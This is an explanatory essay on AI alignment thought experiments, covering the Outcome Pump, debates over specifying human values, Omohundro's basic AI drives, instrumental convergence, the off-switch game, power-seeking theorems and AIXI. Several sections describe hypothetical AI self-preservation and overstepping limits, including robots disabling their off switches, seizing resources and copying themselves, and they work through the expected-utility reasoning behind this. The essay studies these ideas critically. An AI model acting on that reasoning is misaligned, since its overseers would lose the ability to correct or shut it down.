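The device can also favour some outcomes without requiring any of them. Yudkowsky's example is a coin toss with a 99 per cent chance of a reset after heads and a 1 per cent chance after tails. On a single toss, the chance of heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the chance of tails without a reset is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. A reset only leads to another toss with the same chances, so the final odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

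An outcome's final probability is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of avoiding a reset. A user can therefore ask for as much of something as possible without knowing how much is possible. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that spits out money. If a $10 payout has a 99.999999 per cent chance of triggering a reset and a $100 payout has a 99.99999 per cent chance, the $100 payout is ten times as likely to avoid one.

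Yudkowsky gives no figures for the fire, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that without the device, the mother has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rescued and ending up 50 metres from the centre, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being thrown 200 metres by an explosion. Otherwise she stays at the centre. On a weak setting, the chance of no reset is 10^((d − 200)/100), where d is her distance from the centre in metres. On a strong setting, it is 10^((d − 200)/10). The table shows each outcome's ordinary probability multiplied by its chance of no reset.

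| Outcome | Distance | Ordinary probability | Product, weak setting | Product, strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 0 m | nearly 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Rescue | 50 m | 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Explosion | 200 m | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

With the same wish, increasing the strength of selection changes the more likely outcome from rescue to explosion. On the weak setting, rescue is about 32 times as likely as the explosion. On the strong setting, the explosion is 10¹² times as likely as rescue, provided the device is much less likely to break down than the building is to explode.

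The device has to be powerful for the story to work. When selection is weak, the result depends mostly on what is ordinarily likely, and buildings rarely explode. A tester using the weak setting would usually find the mother still inside, with a rescue in about three of every 1,000 trials and an explosion in only about one of every 10,000. The tester might conclude that the request was harmless but the device needed more power. As selection gets stronger, the result depends less on ordinary likelihood and more on the exact wording of the request. Yudkowsky adds that a nuclear weapon would move the mother further than an exploding gas main, and that a more powerful device might throw her out of the Solar System.

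### What the wish left out

In Yudkowsky's story, if the son rewords his request to rule out explosions, his mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He could then rule out falls, crumbling walls, and a rescue worker who carries out her body after the fire. Yudkowsky compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering one sum at a time. The Open-Source Wish Project, which he quotes, drafted wishes in this style. Its wish for immortality specifies how fast the body should heal and limits serious illness to ten days in a row or fifteen in a year.

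The son will never finish the list, because he has no complete version in his head to copy. He adds to it by imagining an outcome and forbidding it if he would hate it. To replace his judgement, the wish would have to specify how he would judge every possible course of events. His judgements depend on much more than whether his mother lives. He would rather a firefighter escort her out than a giant purple monster seize her and carry her out, but he would prefer the monster to leaving her in the fire. He would accept the death of the family dog if it had run to fetch help. He might hesitate if saving her required the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every surviving copy of a Bach fugue.

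Yudkowsky concludes that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest complete description of something. A million digits of pi have a short description, because a small program can calculate them all, whereas a million random digits almost certainly have none much shorter than the digits themselves. A brain is finite, so a finite description could capture every judgement the son would make. Yudkowsky argues that it would still be long, because people value many things, and these cannot all be reduced to happiness or having descendants. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, also conclude that human values are complex and hard to specify, using examples from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics.

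Nobody has measured the length of this description. In a later comment, Yudkowsky guessed that it would take a few tens of thousands of bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question. He said that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would pose roughly the same problem. He also said that the story is about how much information a system's preferences need and doesn't address how hard it is to supply that information. Within the story, people might be able to type in the answers by hand.

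### Whether a smaller wish could be safe

Yudkowsky also draws the stronger conclusion that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". The story doesn't fully support this, because the son made an unusually dangerous kind of request by asking for as much distance as possible. He could instead have told the device to reset time unless his mother was at least 30 metres away. In the example above, rescue would then be 1,000 times as likely as the explosion, because distance beyond 30 metres would make no difference.

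He would also need to specify that his mother must be alive, since people are commonly brought out of burning buildings dead. With that condition, the device would mostly produce ordinary rescues. His mother might still get burned, but no more often than other people who survive such fires. A one-line wish would be about as safe as calling a fire brigade that always came in time.

This works only if an ordinary rescue is realistic. If the fire had blocked every exit, the most likely way for her to get out alive might still be bizarre, and she might suffer in ways the wish did not mention. More ambitious wishes, such as an end to all disease, may have no ordinary way of coming true. Yudkowsky says that the values a wish will involve are harder to foresee when the wish covers a longer time or a wider area than one burning building.

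With the figures in the table, no setting of the device, however weak, makes rescue the most likely outcome, although Yudkowsky's claim exempts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. As the device gets stronger, the most likely outcome changes directly from her staying inside to the explosion. If the ordinary chance of rescue were 1 in 10, a medium setting could save her nearly two times in three. Weak selection is useful when the desired outcome is already fairly likely, but people need the device least in those cases.

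*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests another exception, for systems that act. The essay argues that what matters most is whether an AI rejects opportunities to go rogue, and that its reasons need not be very human. A firefighter can refuse to use explosives without sharing the family's feelings about Bach. The Outcome Pump only resets time, so it cannot follow a rule about its own conduct, and every precaution has to be expressed as a preferred outcome. An AI could follow such a rule, but it would have to do so in every dangerous situation it actually met.

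### Knowing what people want

The Outcome Pump does not understand its user, but a superintelligence could. A common objection is that this makes the problem easy, because a machine that can't understand the instruction "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and people can simply give that instruction to a machine that does understand it.

Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, replied in "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) that a machine might understand the instruction perfectly and have no goal of following it. This applies the orthogonality thesis to knowledge of what people want.

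Bensinger had no objection to the obvious next step of programming the machine to do what people mean, but he pointed out that programmers would have to write that instruction into an early version, which might be too simple to understand it. They could not ask the finished superintelligence how to write the early code, because it would not exist yet. They would still have to solve the problem of making a machine reliably care about their intentions.

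Bensinger's argument about timing looks weaker now. AI systems learned to interpret everyday requests before anyone built a superintelligence, so developers can use that ability while still shaping a system's behaviour. But his distinction between knowing and caring does not depend on that order.

### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that stories about disastrous wishes contradict themselves. In the story behind his title, programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human pleasure. It puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and ignores their protests.

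Loosemore says such a machine would know that it makes mistakes. It would know that abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it often has to stop a search before finishing. If its programmers told it that the drip was plainly not what they had meant, it would have strong evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. To carry on anyway, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks a machine could not coherently believe this while knowing it was fallible, so it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. He denies that he is assuming human values, because his argument requires only that the machine be consistent.

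In an online discussion, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, one commenter replied that the machine need not be overconfident about anything. It could update its beliefs in response to the protests and accept that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would still act the same way, because its goal was never to do what they wanted. Another commenter suggested that "goal infallibility" would be a better name for what Loosemore was attacking. If a machine's goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a recorded sample, it may use advice on chemistry, but arguments about true happiness will give it no reason to conclude that it has misread its goal.

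These replies seem right about a machine with an exact goal. An employee who hears that she misread her instructions will regard this as a mistake because she wants to do what her employer meant, and Loosemore assumes that the machine wants this too. His argument is stronger if the goal is vague. A gardener asked to make a garden "nice" has to work out what the owner would like, so the owner's horror at a plan is good evidence that the gardener has got it wrong. One participant thought the real disagreement was that one side imagines goals that specify every detail, while the other imagines goals that leave the details open.

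Loosemore also conceded in the discussion that with certain planning mechanisms "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" that he had criticised. He was not worried, because he thought such a machine would behave incoherently throughout its development and never learn enough to outwit humanity. This claim is more modest than his charge that the stories contradict themselves. It could well be true, but it is about what engineers can build, so logic alone cannot establish it.

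Loosemore also discussed the complaint that he had redefined "superintelligence" as something too smart to behave this way. He replied that there can be substantive grounds for distinguishing two kinds of system. In his paper, the dangerous kind reasons with explicit statements and computes a utility for every outcome. The kind he favours reaches an answer by balancing many weak constraints at once, so no single line of code contains the goal. He counted the world's roughly seven billion humans as working examples of this kind, and found no example of the other kind at a human level. Today's language models are neural networks, which are closer to the kind he favoured. The image of a machine with one badly written instruction is therefore less relevant to them, but this does not show what they will pursue.

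### The dispute over language models

Language models learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released that March, was evidence against MIRI's older view. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended, even when their words were inexact.

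Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected an AI to have trouble understanding human values. But he thought MIRI had described two other problems as hard. One was to specify a way to measure how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could judge it. The other was to make a machine pursue the outcomes that this measure rated as good. As evidence he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett argued that people could soon ask a language model whether an outcome was good, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer.

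Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was getting values into a superintelligence's preferences, and that the more complex the values, the harder this would be. He said that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict human judgements. He compared progress in prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which might need good bearings but has a much bigger problem. He also admitted that he had not expected GPT-4. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim that Barnett had explicitly rejected.

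Other people in the discussion asked how much a short instruction to consult GPT-4 would achieve. One pointed out that an instruction to phone a stranger and ask what is good would be just as short, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Another replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, whereas developers might build a language model into the system's own reasoning. A third argued that a better understanding of the world makes all goals simpler to specify, not only human values, so training might still favour an unwanted goal that is simpler than the intended one.

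In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay, saying that people were misrepresenting the story as a claim that superintelligences would struggle to understand human values. He points out that the story doesn't contain an AI, and says it is about the complexity of what a superintelligence would need to *want*.

Barnett replied below the essay that he was disputing a larger argument rather than the story itself. People had used the story in that argument to show how hard it is to specify what one wants. If developers had a reliable measure of good outcomes, he wrote, they would only have to make an AI care about that measure, which would be simpler than making it care about everything people value. Yudkowsky objected that the measure would have to exist physically. If it were a person pressing a button, for instance, the AI might drug the person or seize the button. Barnett was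 more optimistic that people could supervise an AI without losing control of the measure, partly because judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it.

Yudkowsky is right that GPT-4 does not refute his story, since a better-informed son would still have got an explosion from the same setting. But Barnett is right that the story is now a weaker warning about specification, because developers no longer need to write down every exception by hand if a model can recognise most of them. *Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved*, a question posted on LessWrong in January 2025, makes the similar point that language models could already explain how to save a grandmother from a burning house without suggesting anything monstrous, but no robot could carry out the rescue as safely as a firefighter.

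A model could also fail at a task even when it could correctly answer questions about it. The writer Gwern reported that for about a year he had regularly asked ChatGPT for a poem that did not rhyme. It nearly always produced rhymes, although it could correctly identify which words rhymed. An older model without the same training from human feedback did not have this problem, so he blamed the training, while another commenter thought that the model wasn't capable enough.

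Another commenter asked Yudkowsky why he thought GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of them itself. The model's answers could not settle this, because a system that shared people's values might give the same answers as one that only predicted them.

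## The chess robot and the coffee robot

Unlike the Outcome Pump, a machine that plans has to allow for whatever might stop it, including people who can switch it off. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) illustrates this in *The Basic AI Drives* with a robot whose goal is to play chess. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety.

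### Three harmless goals

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the argument. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays no chess while it is off. It should also try to get more resources if they would help it play better, and resist a new goal if that would mean less chess. The arguments for copying itself and improving its algorithms have the same form. Each combines a goal with a fact about the world, and none involves emotion.

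In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. On a lecture slide, Russell summarizes the off-switch argument in three steps: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch.

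An older example comes from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He suggested that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Fetching coffee takes a few minutes, but nobody knows how much computing a proof would need, and no amount would be enough if the hypothesis is false.

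We would say that a person who guarded an off switch this fiercely was afraid of death, and that one who seized the world's computers was greedy. These robots would do both because it helps them complete their tasks, which is also why the coffee robot would look for a clean cup.

### What the off switch is worth

The figures here are illustrative, because none of these writers gives any for the coffee robot. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and failing is worth 0, and that there is a 20 per cent chance somebody will switch it off on the way. If nothing else can go wrong and the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80.

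The robot could disable the switch first, which would make the delivery certain. If doing so lowers its utility by 0.01, perhaps because the coffee gets slightly cold, its expected utility is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so it disables the switch. If the switch is behind a locked panel and disabling it lowers the robot's utility by 0.25, its expected utility is 0.75, so it leaves the switch alone. The robot disables the switch only if doing so lowers its utility by less than 0.20, the expected loss from the risk of interruption.

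The robot's calculation gives no weight to its own survival. Suppose its only goal is that the coffee arrives, and a colleague is certain to bring the coffee once the robot is switched off. The robot will then switch itself off, without the hesitation that a fear of death might cause, because doing so raises the probability that the coffee arrives from 0.99 to 1.

The example also shows why the robot in these stories must be capable. A simple robot might not know that it has an off switch, or might have no way to disable it that gives up less than 0.20. A more capable robot is more likely to find one, but it might also find a way to avoid interruption that gives up even less, such as asking people to let it finish. The argument establishes that the robot has a reason to prevent the interruption, but how it would do so depends on its other options.

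### Instrumental convergence

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom turned this reasoning into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. The five such goals he discusses are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

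Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis complements his orthogonality thesis, which holds that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. He argues that people could still predict some of what it would do to reach its goal, whether that was counting sand or calculating pi. They could not predict the details, just as Yudkowsky could not predict which turns his friend would take on the way to the airport.

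Bostrom's claim is more cautious than Omohundro's. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on the same architecture. Bostrom says only that each instrumental goal is useful in many situations, and he describes others in which it is not. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An AI with reliable expert advisers might likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own.

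Self-preservation could also take an unfamiliar form. Most people value survival for its own sake, but a program that can make exact copies of itself may not care which copy continues. Bostrom thinks such a program would care more about keeping its final goals than about keeping any particular body. A chess robot would lose nothing it values by dismantling itself after sending a copy to a faster computer.

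An AI's reason to keep its goals has exceptions. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would decline to give itself an instinct for retaliation. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a case in which it might accept one. If the AI adds a desire for retribution to its utility function and lets its rivals inspect the change, they will know it would retaliate even at a loss to itself, and may leave it alone. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds the case of a system so poor that it accepts payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products.

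Modest goals can reduce the problem but may not remove it. The Outcome Pump became much safer when the son asked for at least 30 metres instead of as much distance as possible. Bostrom considers an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking carried no penalty and no other action had a higher expected utility. Even a small fixed penalty for each check would eventually make it stop, but it would still have a reason to prevent interruptions until then.

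Bostrom also describes exceptions to the tendency to seek resources. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find that more aren't worth the effort, and an agent with equally powerful rivals may find that the rivals already own everything. He argues that the tendency is strongest in a superintelligence with no rivals, which could launch a single self-copying probe and have its copies spread to other stars.

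### The word "drive"

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests a psychological urge that we can sometimes resist by willpower. He compares the instrumental goals to filing a tax return. People with very different aims file one every year because the trouble they would get into for not filing would interfere with nearly all of those aims, but nobody would normally say that they have a drive to file.

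The chess robot has no drive like hunger, which continues even when eating would be a bad idea, as it does for someone on a diet. Its interest in its off switch is more like people's interest in filing tax returns, which they would stop doing, and wouldn't miss, if the government abolished income tax. The robot's interest would disappear just as completely if the switch no longer affected how much chess it played. Omohundro later gave a similar account, describing the drives as economic in the sense that a system doesn't have to obey them but will be worse off if it doesn't.

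Omohundro is less careful in his talk, where he says the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The phrase conveys how little the robot would care about the people it harmed, but readers may also imagine cruelty or a taste for power. He also imagines designers who make a system feel nauseous at the thought of changing its own code, and says the system would build other agents to make the changes instead. If this revulsion resembled a human's, the system might well reject that plan too. Omohundro treats the nausea as an obstacle between the system and its goal, but the designers may have changed what the system wants.

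It is hard to discuss AI motives without using ordinary mental words. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, whose title denies one of Omohundro's drives, Salib (2026) refers freely to the fears, beliefs and goals of AI systems, but explains in a footnote that readers can take these as metaphors, because the argument only requires systems to act as if they had such states. This caution is useful as long as readers remember that a system can act as if it fears one thing without acting like a frightened person in every other way.

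### The off-switch game

The coffee robot is certain about what it should achieve. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) asks what would change if a robot wanted to do whatever was best for a person but was unsure what that was. In the game, the robot moves first and has three options. It can bypass the person and act immediately, which gives her utility *U*. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

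The robot doesn't know *U*, which may be negative. Suppose, to use illustrative figures again, that it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants the coffee, which would then be worth 1 to her. But there is a 40 per cent chance that her doctor has told her to avoid coffee, in which case it would be worth −1. If she always makes the right decision, the three options compare as follows:

| The robot's choice | Expected utility |
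|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |

The robot waits, and it has a reason to keep the off switch working, because if she presses it, the robot learns that the coffee would have been bad for her. In general, waiting is worth the expected value of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the value of the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

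If her decision has nothing to do with *U*, waiting is never better than the best of the robot's other options. The robot defers to her only because it can learn about *U* from her choice.

Whether the robot waits therefore depends on how good her decisions are. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever is at stake, waiting is worth 0.6 − *e* in the example above, and the robot will wait as long as *e* is below 0.4. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that she wants the coffee, acting immediately is worth 0.98 and waiting is worth 0.99 − *e*. It will then wait only if she makes fewer than one mistake in a hundred decisions. In this simple version, the robot defers to her only when she is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

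Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer to its user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether something had gone wrong, so it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. But a very confident robot would treat an adult the same way. If it were completely certain of the adult's preferences, it would defer to her only if she never made a mistake.

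Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warranted reduced the value it produced, and that the loss grew faster when it had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

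Later versions of the game support the basic result but make it less reassuring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that if people are not perfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI may then have an incentive to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational, for example if it knows something important that the human doesn't. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, doesn't always make the AI more willing to defer.

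The robot in the off-switch game also differs from the coffee robot in its final goal, which is to do what is good for the person. Uncertainty about her wishes would not make a paperclip maximiser defer to her, because her wishes don't affect how many paperclips there are. As Bensinger pointed out about the genie, a machine might know what people want and not care. The off-switch game models what a robot would do if its designers had already made it care.

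### The charge of projection

Several well-known critics think these stories are themselves anthropomorphic. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that they project human ambition onto machines, and so have the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They think people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because evolution happened to give our species both.

Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, named after the murderous computer in *2001*, makes a similar argument about survival. Until recently, the only known agents with goals were products of natural selection, which shaped them to stay alive and shaped humans to resist people who try to override their goals. A charismatic cult leader can sometimes overcome these motives and even drive followers to suicide, but this is rare. The article concludes that nobody should expect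 digital agents to share these motives unless people breed the agents under blind selection.

Neither Omohundro nor Russell assumes that the robot simply wants to stay alive. If they did, the objection that they anthropomorphize it would be a good one. Russell writes in Scientific American that a machine would want to preserve itself because it can't achieve its purpose if it is dead, not because the wish is innate or people introduced it. Omohundro answered the same objection by saying that his argument applies to anything that tries to accomplish something, including committees, companies and bacteria. A company, for example, can defend itself against a takeover without having a survival instinct.

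The reply answers the critics' charge as they state it. The robots in these stories seem ruthless because their inventors have removed human motives. A human assistant would not kill a colleague to deliver a coffee, because she cares about her colleague, her reputation and staying out of prison. The coffee robot cares only about delivering the coffee, so it has no reason to hold back. Doubts about whether real machines would be like this are better directed at the single goal and the ability to plan, which the stories do assume.

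Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to how the robot is supposed to plan. It makes much the same point about chess programs as Müller and Cannon, arguing that such a program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the positions and moves it examines. This is right about chess programs, but Omohundro's robot is different. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish its goal, so his robot's search space already includes its own power cable. His argument does not show that a better chess program would turn into such a robot.

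Another objection is that designers could add safeguards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with LeCun, Facebook's AI expert, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The coffee robot is a counterexample to this as a general claim, because nobody gave it a goal of surviving. But the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Omohundro says that the drives will appear unless designers counteract them, and in 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines good goals would be extremely hard. He added that simple proposals tend to create complicated incentives, which lead to the same behaviour again. The remaining disagreement is about how difficult the engineering is, which thought experiments cannot settle.

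### The power-seeking theorems

The stories also don't show how many goals would lead to this behaviour. Omohundro and Bostrom argued from examples, and several researchers have tried to prove a more general result. They usually study *power*, roughly an agent's ability to influence what happens, because survival, information and resources can all increase it.

Suppose a robot's day can end in five ways. If someone switches it off, only one ending is possible, but if it stays on, it can choose any of the other four. If each ending has a random value, with none favoured, each is equally likely to be the best, so there is an 80 per cent chance that the robot will prefer to stay on. The figure depends on how the modeller divides up the endings. If the four that require the robot to be on count as one, the chance is only 50 per cent.

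Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems in 2021 that make this reasoning precise. The philosopher Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that Turner's group, too, determines what "most" goals favour by treating outcomes as interchangeable. The agents in their theorems move through a finite set of states and maximise a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares divides the world into regions and has fixed rules for how resources in one region produce more resources later. Tarsney thinks these results are valuable but too dependent on particular kinds of goals and environments to establish Bostrom's broad thesis.

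Two philosophers published stronger criticisms in 2024. David Thorstad examined the theorems and argued that they don't establish what they are said to, and that they give no strong support to worries about catastrophe. In "Instrumental Divergence", Dmitri Gallow argued that some instrumental goals are convergent but that seeking power is not one of them. He warned that definitions can make the claim about power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, every agent has a reason to want it. According to Tarsney, both arguments mainly find that the claim lacks support and do not try to prove it false.

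Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the claim. In his model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in one of at least three outcomes. He calls a set of probabilities for these outcomes a *lottery*. A robot that is off has only one lottery available, the one that would result without its involvement. With some idealisation, a robot that is on can get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it may have others available as well.

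He then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly chosen final goals. The random process must favour no outcome over another and rule out no range of goals, and the agent must almost certainly care about something. He examines four ways in which one position could give an agent more power than another:

| The more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses between the two |
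|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other position and at least one more | More likely than not to choose power, but not certain |
| A set of lotteries that extends beyond the other set in every direction | Almost certain to choose power |
| More lotteries, but only after one swaps the labels of the outcomes | At least as likely as not to choose power, and sometimes exactly 50:50 |
| A set that extends further in every direction, after the same swap | More likely than not to choose power, but not certain |

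Tarsney admits that the first two results are fairly elementary mathematics, but they are still informative, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some small loss or risk to reach it. The coffee robot did this when it gave up 0.01 to disable its switch. But real options rarely meet the conditions of these results. Going to university opens up some careers but takes years that one could have devoted to others, so neither choice includes everything the other offers.

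Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes, but a restaurant with four dishes can illustrate it. At the first table, the diner rules out one dish and the kitchen picks at random from the other three. At the second, she favours one dish, which gives it a 1/2 chance and each of the others a 1/6 chance. Which table gives her more useful power depends on what she likes. If she likes everything except liver, she will choose the first table, where she is certain to get a dish she likes, over the second, where her chance is 5/6. If she likes only the soufflé, she will choose the second, where her chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

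### Which assumptions do the work

This matters less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility could do no better, and he shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The prediction therefore becomes more reliable as an agent approaches absolute power, which meets Laymon's condition for applying an ideal case to real ones. It is much less reliable for an AI among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and might mean losing other things it values. Even an agent that could gain absolute power might decline it if its prospects were already very good or if it would have to sacrifice too much.

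The results also depend on the agent being a maximiser. Omohundro argued that every self-improving AI would become one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, wasting petrol. An AI that inspected its own design would, he thought, remove such faults before anyone could exploit them. Bostrom is less convinced, because an inconsistent agent may lose very little if it refuses all bets or never meets a clever bookmaker. Tarsney's proofs assume that agents maximise expected utility, but he is sceptical of arguments that sufficiently optimised agents must do so.

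An agent may have preferences about its own conduct as well as about outcomes. For instance, a robot might refuse to touch its off switch even if it expected that refusing would mean losing the coffee. Tarsney accepts that if such aversions are possible, no instrumental goal is absolutely convergent. He suggests that an agent might still be more likely than not to seek power, because someone who knows nothing about the agent should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it.

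That suggestion depends on the assumption of ignorance, which is the easiest of the assumptions to question. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. They may succeed in giving it an aversion to power, or they may accidentally reward it for acquiring power. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real systems will be close to random, and he allows that these goals might predictably make them uninterested in power. Experiments are needed to find out how language models behave.

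An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. In the coffee example, the robot has a reason to stop the person who might press the switch only if she has a reason to stop it, so the danger comes partly from her.

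## AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power

The stories about paperclips, coffee and chess assume that a very capable agent finds good plans, but they do not describe how. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave a complete description of such an agent, called AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and expanded it into a book in 2005. Armstrong began his defence of the orthogonality thesis with AIXI. It has unlimited computing power, and a single equation determines everything it does. Hutter thought there were strong arguments that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent.

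Yudkowsky (2015) compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics lesson, which is unrealistic but has to be understood before students can move on to anything more complicated. AIXI is useful for studying motives because readers can check exactly what its choices depend on.

### How AIXI chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Suppose AIXI can only press a left button or a right button. So far it has pressed left, right and left again, and has received a reward of 1 each time.

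AIXI doesn't know what produces these rewards, so it considers every computer program that could. One program gives a reward of 1 for any press. Another rewards the first press and then only presses that switch buttons. Both fit the history. AIXI discards a program that rewards only the right-hand button, because it doesn't fit. Infinitely many programs remain, including some that describe very odd worlds, such as one that rewards every press up to the thousandth and none after that.

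Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of binary digits, or bits, in the program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more than complicated ones. The weight equals the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 1 in 8 for a particular 3-bit program and 1 in 32 for a particular 5-bit program. Ray Solomonoff used such weights in the 1960s to predict sequences, and Hutter extended the method to an agent that acts.

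AIXI then looks ahead to the last step of its life. It works out what total reward each program would pay for each plan, multiplies by the program's weight, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest sum. A plan can include decisions that depend on what AIXI observes in the meantime. At step *k*, the rule is:

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ

Here ξ is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

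| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a, o, r | An action, an observation and a reward, with a small letter or number for the step |
| k, m | The current step and the last step |
| q, ℓ(q) | A program that might be the environment, and its length in bits |
| U | The computer that runs the programs, which fixes the language they are in |
| ξ (xi) | The total weight of the programs that fit both the history and one possible future |
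| Σ | Add up over every observation and reward that could come next |
| max | Assume the best action at that later step |
| arg max | Take the action that makes the whole sum largest |

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that AIXI has one step left and can choose between two actions. Only two programs fit its history, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing both weights by their sum turns them into probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 without changing which action AIXI chooses.

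| Action | Reward under the 3-bit program | Reward under the 5-bit program | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.52 |

AIXI chooses B.

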